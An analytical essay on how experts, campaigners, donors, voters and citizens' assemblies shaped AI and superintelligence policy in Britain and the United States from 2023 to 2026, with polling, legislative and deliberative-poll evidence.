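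Experts still had private access to politicians in 2026. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion in April between American and Chinese scientists on what he called the "existential threat" from AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised him for including the Chinese scientists. Sanders also arranged an hour-long September briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Senators can ask basic questions at a closed briefing without embarrassment, but voters don't hear the answers.

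### An experiment on state legislators

The best evidence on what gets a lawmaker's attention predates ChatGPT. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment run with an AI think tank in late 2021. The offices of nearly all American state legislators, more than 7,300 in total, each received one of six versions of an email, assigned at random.

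Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each email also stressed either competition over technology or the ethical implications of AI. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Every email invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

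The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, 128 would have done so after expert information and 134 after a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

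The frame also made no clear difference with either party. Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had done little on AI before. The link with staff and session length is a problem for campaigners, because the legislatures with the fewest sources of advice were also the hardest to reach by email.

Some of the increase may be due to the links themselves, since a story about a wrongful arrest gives people more reason to click than an organisation's home page does. Clicks and webinar attendance are also weak evidence of influence on legislation. A member of staff may have clicked without telling the legislator, and a legislator who attended the webinar may have left unconvinced or found no bill to support. None of the emails asked for a vote, so the experiment can show what gets an office's brief attention but not what changes policy.

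It also did not test warnings about superintelligence. A story about an arrest describes something that happened to a named man, which no story about a future system can do. Research on substance use also suggests that personal stories help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The recipients were politicians already known for their work on the subject, so the result may not hold for lawmakers who have never thought about an issue.

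Surveys of lawmakers are much smaller. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states to study whether AI, which at first seemed bipartisan, would divide the parties. Those 129 were less than 2% of the legislators emailed in 2021, and legislators who care about AI were probably more willing to respond. The paper also includes four case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, but all four concerned laws that passed, so they reveal little about why other bills failed.

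### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, talked to lawmakers one at a time. In late 2024 its staff began asking British parliamentarians for meetings, where they explained the risk of extinction and invited the parliamentarians to sign a statement. Signatories call superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and ask Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems.

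*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Nearly half of the politicians ControlAI met who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. About three staff did this work.

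Almost all these figures come from ControlAI. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and let ControlAI comment on a draft of the post. lgonza declares this conflict of interest in the post. The number of signatories is easier to trust than the number of meetings because ControlAI names its supporters, who include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds.

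The post ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics, counting 16 months from December 2024. ControlAI's own accounts give September or November 2024 as the start, which would make it somewhat slower. Friends of the Earth, one of the eight campaigns in the comparison, got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change after about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act within three and a half years of the climate campaign's launch. Signing a motion takes less commitment than signing ControlAI's statement, but the climate campaign led to a law and had far more public support. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which it estimates produced only five to ten signatures.

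#### What the signatories agreed to

In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI adviser recalls that staffers and MPs predicted nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians signed. Extinction was the least compelling theme in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but those respondents read a few lines on a screen, whereas the parliamentarians could question someone for half an hour. The parliamentarians had also agreed to meet, so they may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues.

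One parliamentarian interrupted the adviser to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The adviser now raises practical steps earlier in each meeting. Lawmakers differed more by whether they had dealt with other coordination problems, such as the environment, than by whether they were Conservative or Labour.

ControlAI has since begun to argue for prohibiting superintelligence. This goes further than what the 125 signatories endorsed, so they should not all be counted as supporters of a ban. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, said that success would mean guardrails and formal recognition of the threat, but also "serious and significant investment" in British AI.

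#### What followed

Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on the causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

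The government conceded less, maintaining in December 2025 that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. By July 2026, Ahmed reports, a new prime minister had given the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. This shows that AI had risen on the government's agenda, but not that ControlAI caused the rise.

Companies concentrated on ministers rather than ordinary members of Parliament. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry had almost nine times as many meetings as everyone else combined. These counts show whom ministers met most often, but they do not measure lobbying on superintelligence, because many of the meetings may have concerned investment or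 software for hospitals.

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. It had briefed a total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026). Andrea, Tegmark and others testified at hearings held by the Canadian Parliament.

### Money on both sides in America

AI companies and their investors funded much of both the American campaign against stricter regulation and the campaign for it. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light federal rules, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from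 Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the two networks' results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

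Leading the Future won a larger share of its races, but it had backed many candidates in safe seats, so the contest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is more informative. Bores lost a Democratic primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. His defeat also mobilised opponents of Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million.

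Donors also could not count on the candidates they helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then came out for state AI regulations that its funders opposed. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. Their money therefore explains little about the November result.

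In Congress, the companies wanted a single federal standard that would override, or "preempt", state laws, which they considered a costly patchwork. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws he considered onerous, and to consider withholding grants. Governors and lawmakers of both parties objected, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democratic state legislators meanwhile shared bill texts and compared notes on lobbyists in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026).

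Opponents of regulation have an advantage that spending totals do not reflect. A federal bill must pass both houses and avoid a veto, so lobbyists who want no law need to block it at only one of these stages.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. FLI organised the event and nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Despite its name, the event was a day of speeches, and its audience was not chosen by lottery as it would be for a citizens' assembly.

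Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power, but their remedies would be hard to combine in one law. Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI, and he hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon said "we're not doomers" and wanted to stop exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Checking China's compliance with a treaty would require the kind of contact that Bannon wanted to cut off.

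*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States, and wanted companies to police their own safety. But voters' anger gave him a reason to act on electricity costs, and he scheduled a vote on a bill to protect households from increases caused by data centres.

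### A ban, a draft and an accord

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

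*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly, including any AI that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Specialists would call this artificial general intelligence, and a court might have to decide whether some existing models already qualify. A ban with a narrower definition would be easier to apply but might take effect only after a company had built something dangerous.

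The ban is also stricter than the conditional one FLI proposed in October 2025. In FLI's survey that month, 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI without proof of safety, but fewer than half of them said nobody should ever build it. A permanent ban therefore matches the views of fewer people than a conditional one.

In early June, a month before the July break-ins, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a less drastic proposal. Their discussion draft would override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its main safety measure, regular outside audits of the leading developers. Auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough to prevent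 a catastrophe. The draft did not force companies to accept the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

In return, states would be barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate their use. Supporters thought federal auditors would be worth more than a few state laws, especially if time was short. Opponents feared that some child-safety laws would also be overridden, and that states could not tighten their rules if Congress did nothing more. Transformer expected the draft to stall because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the election, and Republican leaders were also sceptical.

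Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, specialists had proposals ready when the summer's break-ins drew attention to the problem.

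The White House preferred voluntary measures. In June Trump had signed an order allowing companies to offer their most advanced models for government testing. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce these in court. The accord was closer to Johnson's position than to either bill.

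### What majorities wanted and what officials did

| What most Americans told pollsters | What officials had done by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies should slow down or stop | Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that does not limit the pace of development |
| Nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Sanders and Casar introduced a stricter ban, which Congress had not passed |
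| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Some states passed laws on transparency and audits, while Congress had only bills and drafts |
| No data centre in their own community | Voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them |

The match is closest in the last row, where people could vote directly and a town could act without Congress. On 9 November the US Senate also voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy projects that includes protections for electricity customers near data centres. Towns have no such power over superintelligence, because a company can develop it elsewhere.

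A poll majority also shows only roughly what people would accept in a law. Someone who wants development to slow down might be satisfied with the accord's auditors or might think only a legal limit would be enough, and the pollsters did not ask respondents to choose between them.

#### Since the midterms

From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. Londono therefore expects only modest bills to have a chance (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). The Cato Institute, which published the piece, favours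 light regulation.

Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act in November and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors. These changes remove much of what companies stood to gain from the bill. They may please more Democrats, but they also make a veto more likely.

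More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents. Democrats had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their powers. Incoming members of Congress include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence.

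In November, a scandal at Nvidia took up much of Congress's attention. Jensen Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the company reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Lawmakers of both parties planned investigations and stricter controls on chip exports, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill. The scandal gave lawmakers someone to blame, and they already had a bill in progress that they could use to respond. It overtook superintelligence within weeks of an election in which 56% of voters had called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor.

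### Speed and public consent

Experts got faster action than campaigners or voters. Guterres took less than two weeks and Sunak about five months, whereas more than three years passed between the extinction statement and the first prominent American bill to ban superintelligence. But most of the quick responses were steps one leader could take alone, such as calling a summit or setting up an institute, and another leader can undo them just as easily. President Biden regulated the largest models by executive order in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

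The closed meetings sacrificed less public consent than their critics sometimes suggest. Testing a model for dangerous abilities imposes no risk on the public, so a government hardly needs a national debate before it starts. Waiting for one while companies released stronger systems would also have been reckless. Governments that had hired testers and legislators who had drafted bills were better placed to respond when the break-ins happened.

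Officials at Bletchley discussed how to make advanced AI safe, and companies that intended to build it took part. The agenda hardly covered whether they should build it at all, or for whose benefit. Wynne found the same problem with the British government's plan for public debate in 2004. Fisher and Severini argue that forecasts of transformative AI rest partly on beliefs about history and technological change, on which computer scientists have no special authority, and they want a broader definition of who counts as an expert.

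Pressure from voters does not show that they consent to a permanent ban either. Casar called the election an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas. But the exit poll did not separate AI from data centres, so a lawmaker who cites it in support of such a ban is claiming a mandate for something voters were not asked about.

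## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI, 2023 to 2026

Organisers of a mini-public choose its members by lottery so that they resemble the population. They give members time, opposing arguments and a chance to discuss them together, none of which the pollsters of autumn 2026 offered. Since 2023 universities, charities and AI companies have held several such exercises on AI, mostly about its present uses. None appears to have considered whether or when anyone should build superintelligence.

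### How a mini-public works

Organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide, according to DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them. Their size varies a good deal. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes citizens' councils of about 15 people who meet for a day or two, while a deliberative poll can involve several hundred. A well-run mini-public usually goes through these steps:

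1. The organisers invite a large random sample of the population and ask who would be willing to take part.
2. They hold a second lottery among the willing, weighted so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics.
3. Members receive a briefing, ideally one that people on different sides have checked for fairness.
4. Experts who disagree with each other present their cases and answer questions.
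5. Members talk in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps the confident from dominating.
6. They draft recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, they instead answer the same questionnaire as at the start.
7. Whoever commissioned the exercise replies in public, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

A good deliberative poll also gives both questionnaires to a control group. If a scandal in the news changes participants' opinions between the two questionnaires, it should change the control group's too, and the organisers can allow for that.

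*From Clicks to Consensus* cites research in which mini-publics deliberated well, overcame polarisation and were hard for elites to manipulate through framing. This partly answers the worry about manipulation, but superintelligence is further from most people's experience than the subjects such groups usually discuss.

### Volunteers and selected participants

Britain's GM Nation? debate shows why organisers choose their participants. The government sponsored this national discussion of genetically modified crops in summer 2003. Anyone could attend one of several hundred public meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. Most of them firmly opposed the crops. But people who choose to take part in a debate about GM crops usually have strong views already.

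The organisers therefore also held ten small discussion groups with 77 people who had taken no active part in the argument. These people were less certain at the start and more willing to see possible benefits. They too became more doubtful as they learned more, so the public's hostility was real, though weaker than the volunteers'.

A lottery reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people can refuse an invitation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures for an assembly at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. At those addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177, about one in 40 of those invited, were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the 177.

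| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Attended (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lived in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Graduates and locals were keener to attend than others, and people on the right were less keen. The weighted lottery overcorrected for the first imbalance, which left graduates underrepresented, and partly corrected the other two. It could not correct for anything the organisers had not measured, such as interest in AI. The organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew little about it. Those people may differ from the members even when they match them in age, schooling and politics.

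### What organisers have tried

#### Ranking the risks of AI, 2023

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to influence technology, asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe for the public. The sample matched census figures for age, sex, income and region. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time, picked the one they preferred and could add their own. Staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44, including the five most popular.

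The top-ranked statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely on them too much. The lowest-ranked was a wish to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild". When staff sorted the statements into 15 categories, human oversight, public understanding and good governance ranked above every specific risk. "Advanced AI", which included systems taking over or developing survival instincts, ranked sixth, behind misuse and unreliable answers.

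The project calls this an "alignment assembly", but almost everyone took part alone at a screen. Only six people met for a discussion with OpenAI. Staff picked them from the first respondents who had asked to join such a discussion. Nobody measured opinions before and after, so the exercise cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. It accepted that over-reliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and listed work it was already doing, but did not commit to any of the six recommendations.

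Other early experiments by companies also had little lasting effect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans for a "constitution", a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. Landemore advised an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design methods of public consultation. She thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

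#### Stanford's forums with Meta and other companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run larger exercises. In October 2024 it held its third forum with Meta, for about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They considered 19 proposals about how AI agents should deal with users, such as whether an agent should remember a person's past behaviour. Participants read lists of the proposals' benefits and drawbacks, talked in small groups and sent questions to experts. About 1,000 others formed a control group.

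Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted to choose for themselves what an AI agent remembers, rather than have the company set a default. In several countries, they were more positive about AI afterwards. They became more likely to believe that agents make people creative and less likely to find proactive agents intrusive, but more doubtful that AI would make people less lonely. In Turkey, the share who used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants learned some facts about AI but still found technical points difficult, such as why it produces false answers.

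A second project brought in more companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online in November 2025. Academics and charities checked the participants' briefing. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but in discussion they were open to medical or financial uses if a person had to approve each final action. Executives at Cohere and Meta welcomed the results but did not name any changes their companies would make.

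#### A national poll on a Colorado law

In October 2025 the same laboratory, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, held a poll on regulation. According to *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The topics included work, health care, housing and the legal duties of the companies involved. The law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. It does not deal with generative AI such as ChatGPT, let alone superintelligence.

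This subject suited a deliberative poll well. A state had already passed the law, other states were considering similar ones, and participants could judge specific provisions and draw on their own experience of applying for a job or a flat.

#### Forty people in Lausanne

The EPFL assembly had fewer members but gave them more control over the agenda. Members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation. On the second, members heard again from Salathé and also from Olga Baranova of the association CH++, then listed their concerns and grouped them into eight issues. On the third, they cut the eight issues to five. On the fourth, they drafted and voted on proposals while staff edited the wording on a large screen.

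Members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit companies' ethics, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In their introduction, they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on the decisions it can make by itself.

Of the 40 members, 39 completed a questionnaire at the end. On average, they said they had become more favourable to AI, and the change was statistically significant. There was no control group, so the change could have had another cause, though the two weekends of discussion are the most likely one. The EPFL AI Center planned to publicise the proposals, but no government had commissioned the assembly, so no official had to respond.

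### What a small group's vote can show

The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. The second and third columns below assume an even split, so p is 0.5. The third column shows roughly how far apart the people who deliberated and their control group must be after the discussion before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

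| Group | Margin of error | Gap needed from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 202 people nationally, 273 controls | 6.9 points | 9 points |
| 52 people in Colorado, 67 controls | 13.6 points | 18 points |
| 40 people at EPFL, no controls | 15.5 points | – |

Suppose 40 citizens voted 24 to 16 to prohibit superintelligence. That is 60% support, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so if the whole population had gone through the same process, support could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. A newspaper that reported "citizens back a ban" would have no good evidence of majority support.

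The formula also overstates the precision of mini-publics because it assumes that each person answers independently. People who have spent four days together influence each other, and one persuasive member can change the views of a whole table. Deliberative polls survey people twice partly because tracking how each person's answers change gives more precision than comparing two groups at the end. But surveying 40 people twice is still not a good way to measure public opinion.

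The reasons that members of an assembly give are more useful than the percentages in its votes. If the 16 opponents of a ban explained that they would accept one only if China did too, a legislator would learn what might change their minds. That argument would remain useful even if the next assembly voted the other way. A poll of 2,000 people can measure how common a view is much more cheaply, but it cannot show what people say after hearing the best argument against that view.

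### The question nobody has asked

| Exercise | Who took part | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, June 2023 | 1,000 online, six of whom met OpenAI | What would make AI safe for the public |
| Stanford and Meta, October 2024 | About 900 in five countries | How AI agents should deal with users |
| Stanford national poll, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | Rules for algorithms that make decisions about people |
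| EPFL, November 2025 | 40 in French-speaking Switzerland | AI in general, on issues the members chose |
| Stanford and several companies, November 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Which tasks agents should do, and with what safeguards |

None of these organisers asked whether or when anyone should build superintelligence, and there is no sign that anyone else has put the question to a mini-public, though a small local group may have discussed it unnoticed. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk weighed the argument for an hour, but they had chosen to attend a book event, so it was closer to a GM Nation? public meeting than to an assembly.

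In 2023 the question could not enter the ranking exercise, because moderators removed statements they could not act on. Their own example was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The rule was sensible for a project meant to help companies test their models, but it meant that participants who objected to AI development altogether could choose only among ways of continuing it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) finds this to be a general weakness of citizens' assemblies, whose members tend to treat the question they receive almost like a mathematical problem and have so far struggled to redefine it.

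When assembly members choose the issues, they may not choose superintelligence. In the survey before the EPFL assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than had the same level of concern about jobs. Yet the assembly's five issues included work but not loss of control. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI safety would probably not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries.

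The post also warns that an early assembly might do harm. If a world assembly on the climate had met in the early 1970s, it might have decided that air pollution was urgent and climate change a problem for later, and governments might have cited that verdict for years. Organisers can reduce this danger by promising a second assembly after a set period. They could also ask members directly about superintelligence and let them conclude that it is unimportant.

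#### Who chooses the experts

The choice of speakers may matter as much as the question. The EPFL members and the participants in Meta's forum became more favourable to AI, whereas the Harvard audience became more worried. The events covered different subjects, so this is not a fair comparison, but people probably respond differently to an AI centre than to a speaker who believes AI will kill everyone.

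The main speaker at the EPFL assembly worked for the centre that organised and partly funded it. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not judge arguments they had not heard. One of their proposals was long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. They may well have wanted this whoever had organised the assembly, because universities were the most trusted institutions in the earlier survey. An organiser with no stake in the outcome would have avoided doubt about whether EPFL had influenced the proposal.

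An assembly on superintelligence would have a harder task, since experts disagree about whether the danger exists. If the organisers gave both camps equal time, they would imply that researchers are evenly split. If they divided the time according to a survey, the division would depend on which survey they used. A reasonable solution is to let each camp pick its own speakers and check the other's briefing, then let assembly members call further witnesses.

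### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed giving a citizens' assembly a part in deciding the pace. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

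Landemore and Tang start from two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials defend the first by arguing that a slowdown at home might let China win the second. Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, but will do so only if he stops trusting the others.

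An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a slowdown by both countries is worth 4 to each, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p on average. It should slow down if 4p is more than 3, or p is above 75%. Enough confidence in each other would therefore give both countries reason to slow down without a world government forcing them.

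In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while the rival slows down is worth more than slowing down together, say 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice even if the rival is certain to slow down, so reassurance that it will do so has no effect.

Which game governments are playing depends on what they believe about the danger. Landemore and Tang argue that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. A president who calls the warnings a hoax will disagree, and so will a general who expects the lead to be decisive and safe. The assembly could therefore help governments that already fear superintelligence trust each other, but it would first have to persuade the others of the danger.

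Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification, as Amodei and Sam Altman have promised. But evaluators hired by a company and applying the company's own risk limits will not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose an independent assembly as a remedy.

The assembly's main weakness is that it would itself depend on evaluators, because ordinary people cannot inspect a data centre or test a model. It could still decide how much risk is acceptable, which needs no technical training, and judge whether the evaluators' evidence was convincing. Its independence would also be hard to secure. Organisers would need China's permission to recruit there and some assurance that Chinese members could speak freely, and American officials would probably doubt any such assurance.

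Some of the infrastructure for a global assembly already exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes one that organisers were then setting up, at first to discuss the climate.

### Speed, cost and discussions run by AI

In-person assemblies are slow and expensive. The EPFL report came out three months after the last meeting, and its acknowledgements list nine organisers and facilitators for 40 members. A global assembly would also need interpreters, travel and visas. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies, concedes that they take a lot of resources and are hard to run on a large scale.

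In response, Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly is well placed to decide how much risk a society should accept, and later to review whether institutions acted properly. It should not diagnose a technical failure, because that requires specialists and may involve information that is dangerous to share. It cannot manage an emergency, but it can decide beforehand what officials may do in one. A minister could then shut down a system within hours of a break-in like those of July 2026, under limits that citizens had debated months earlier.

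That works if the assembly meets before the emergency. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for selection by lot three years before Landemore and Tang's essay. By August 2026 Landemore feared that there was no longer time to start with meetings in person. She proposed three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution.
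2. People from around the world would then debate the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries would hold assemblies and, where possible, referendums, and a final global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text.

The first stage is feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But these users, like the participants in GM Nation?, were self-selected. They had already chosen to use AI, so the interviews left out people who avoid chatbots on principle.

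Landemore admits that such a draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and that later generations corrected them. The comparison holds for rules that people can amend, but not for a decision to build something that nobody can afterwards control, because there might be no later generation able to correct it.

#### What AI adds and what it loses

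Two experiments outside any assembly suggest that AI can help groups find agreement but may make people less willing to take part. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* in which a language model drafted statements for small British groups to agree on, and members preferred its drafts to a human mediator's more often than not. A year later the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment in Germany in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse.

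If the people reluctant to join AI-run deliberation are also those who distrust AI, an AI-run consultation about superintelligence will lose many of its likely critics before it begins. The EPFL members seem to have shared this reluctance. They deliberated without AI, made a point of saying so, and rejected the idea that AI should make decisions for them.

Bias in the models is a further problem. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared the apparent values of 25 models with a survey of 88 countries. The models were often more extreme than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. A summary by such a model could make a disagreement between, say, Nigeria and Sweden look smaller than it is. Landemore suggests having several models argue and recording their differences, though a few companies would still control all the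 models.

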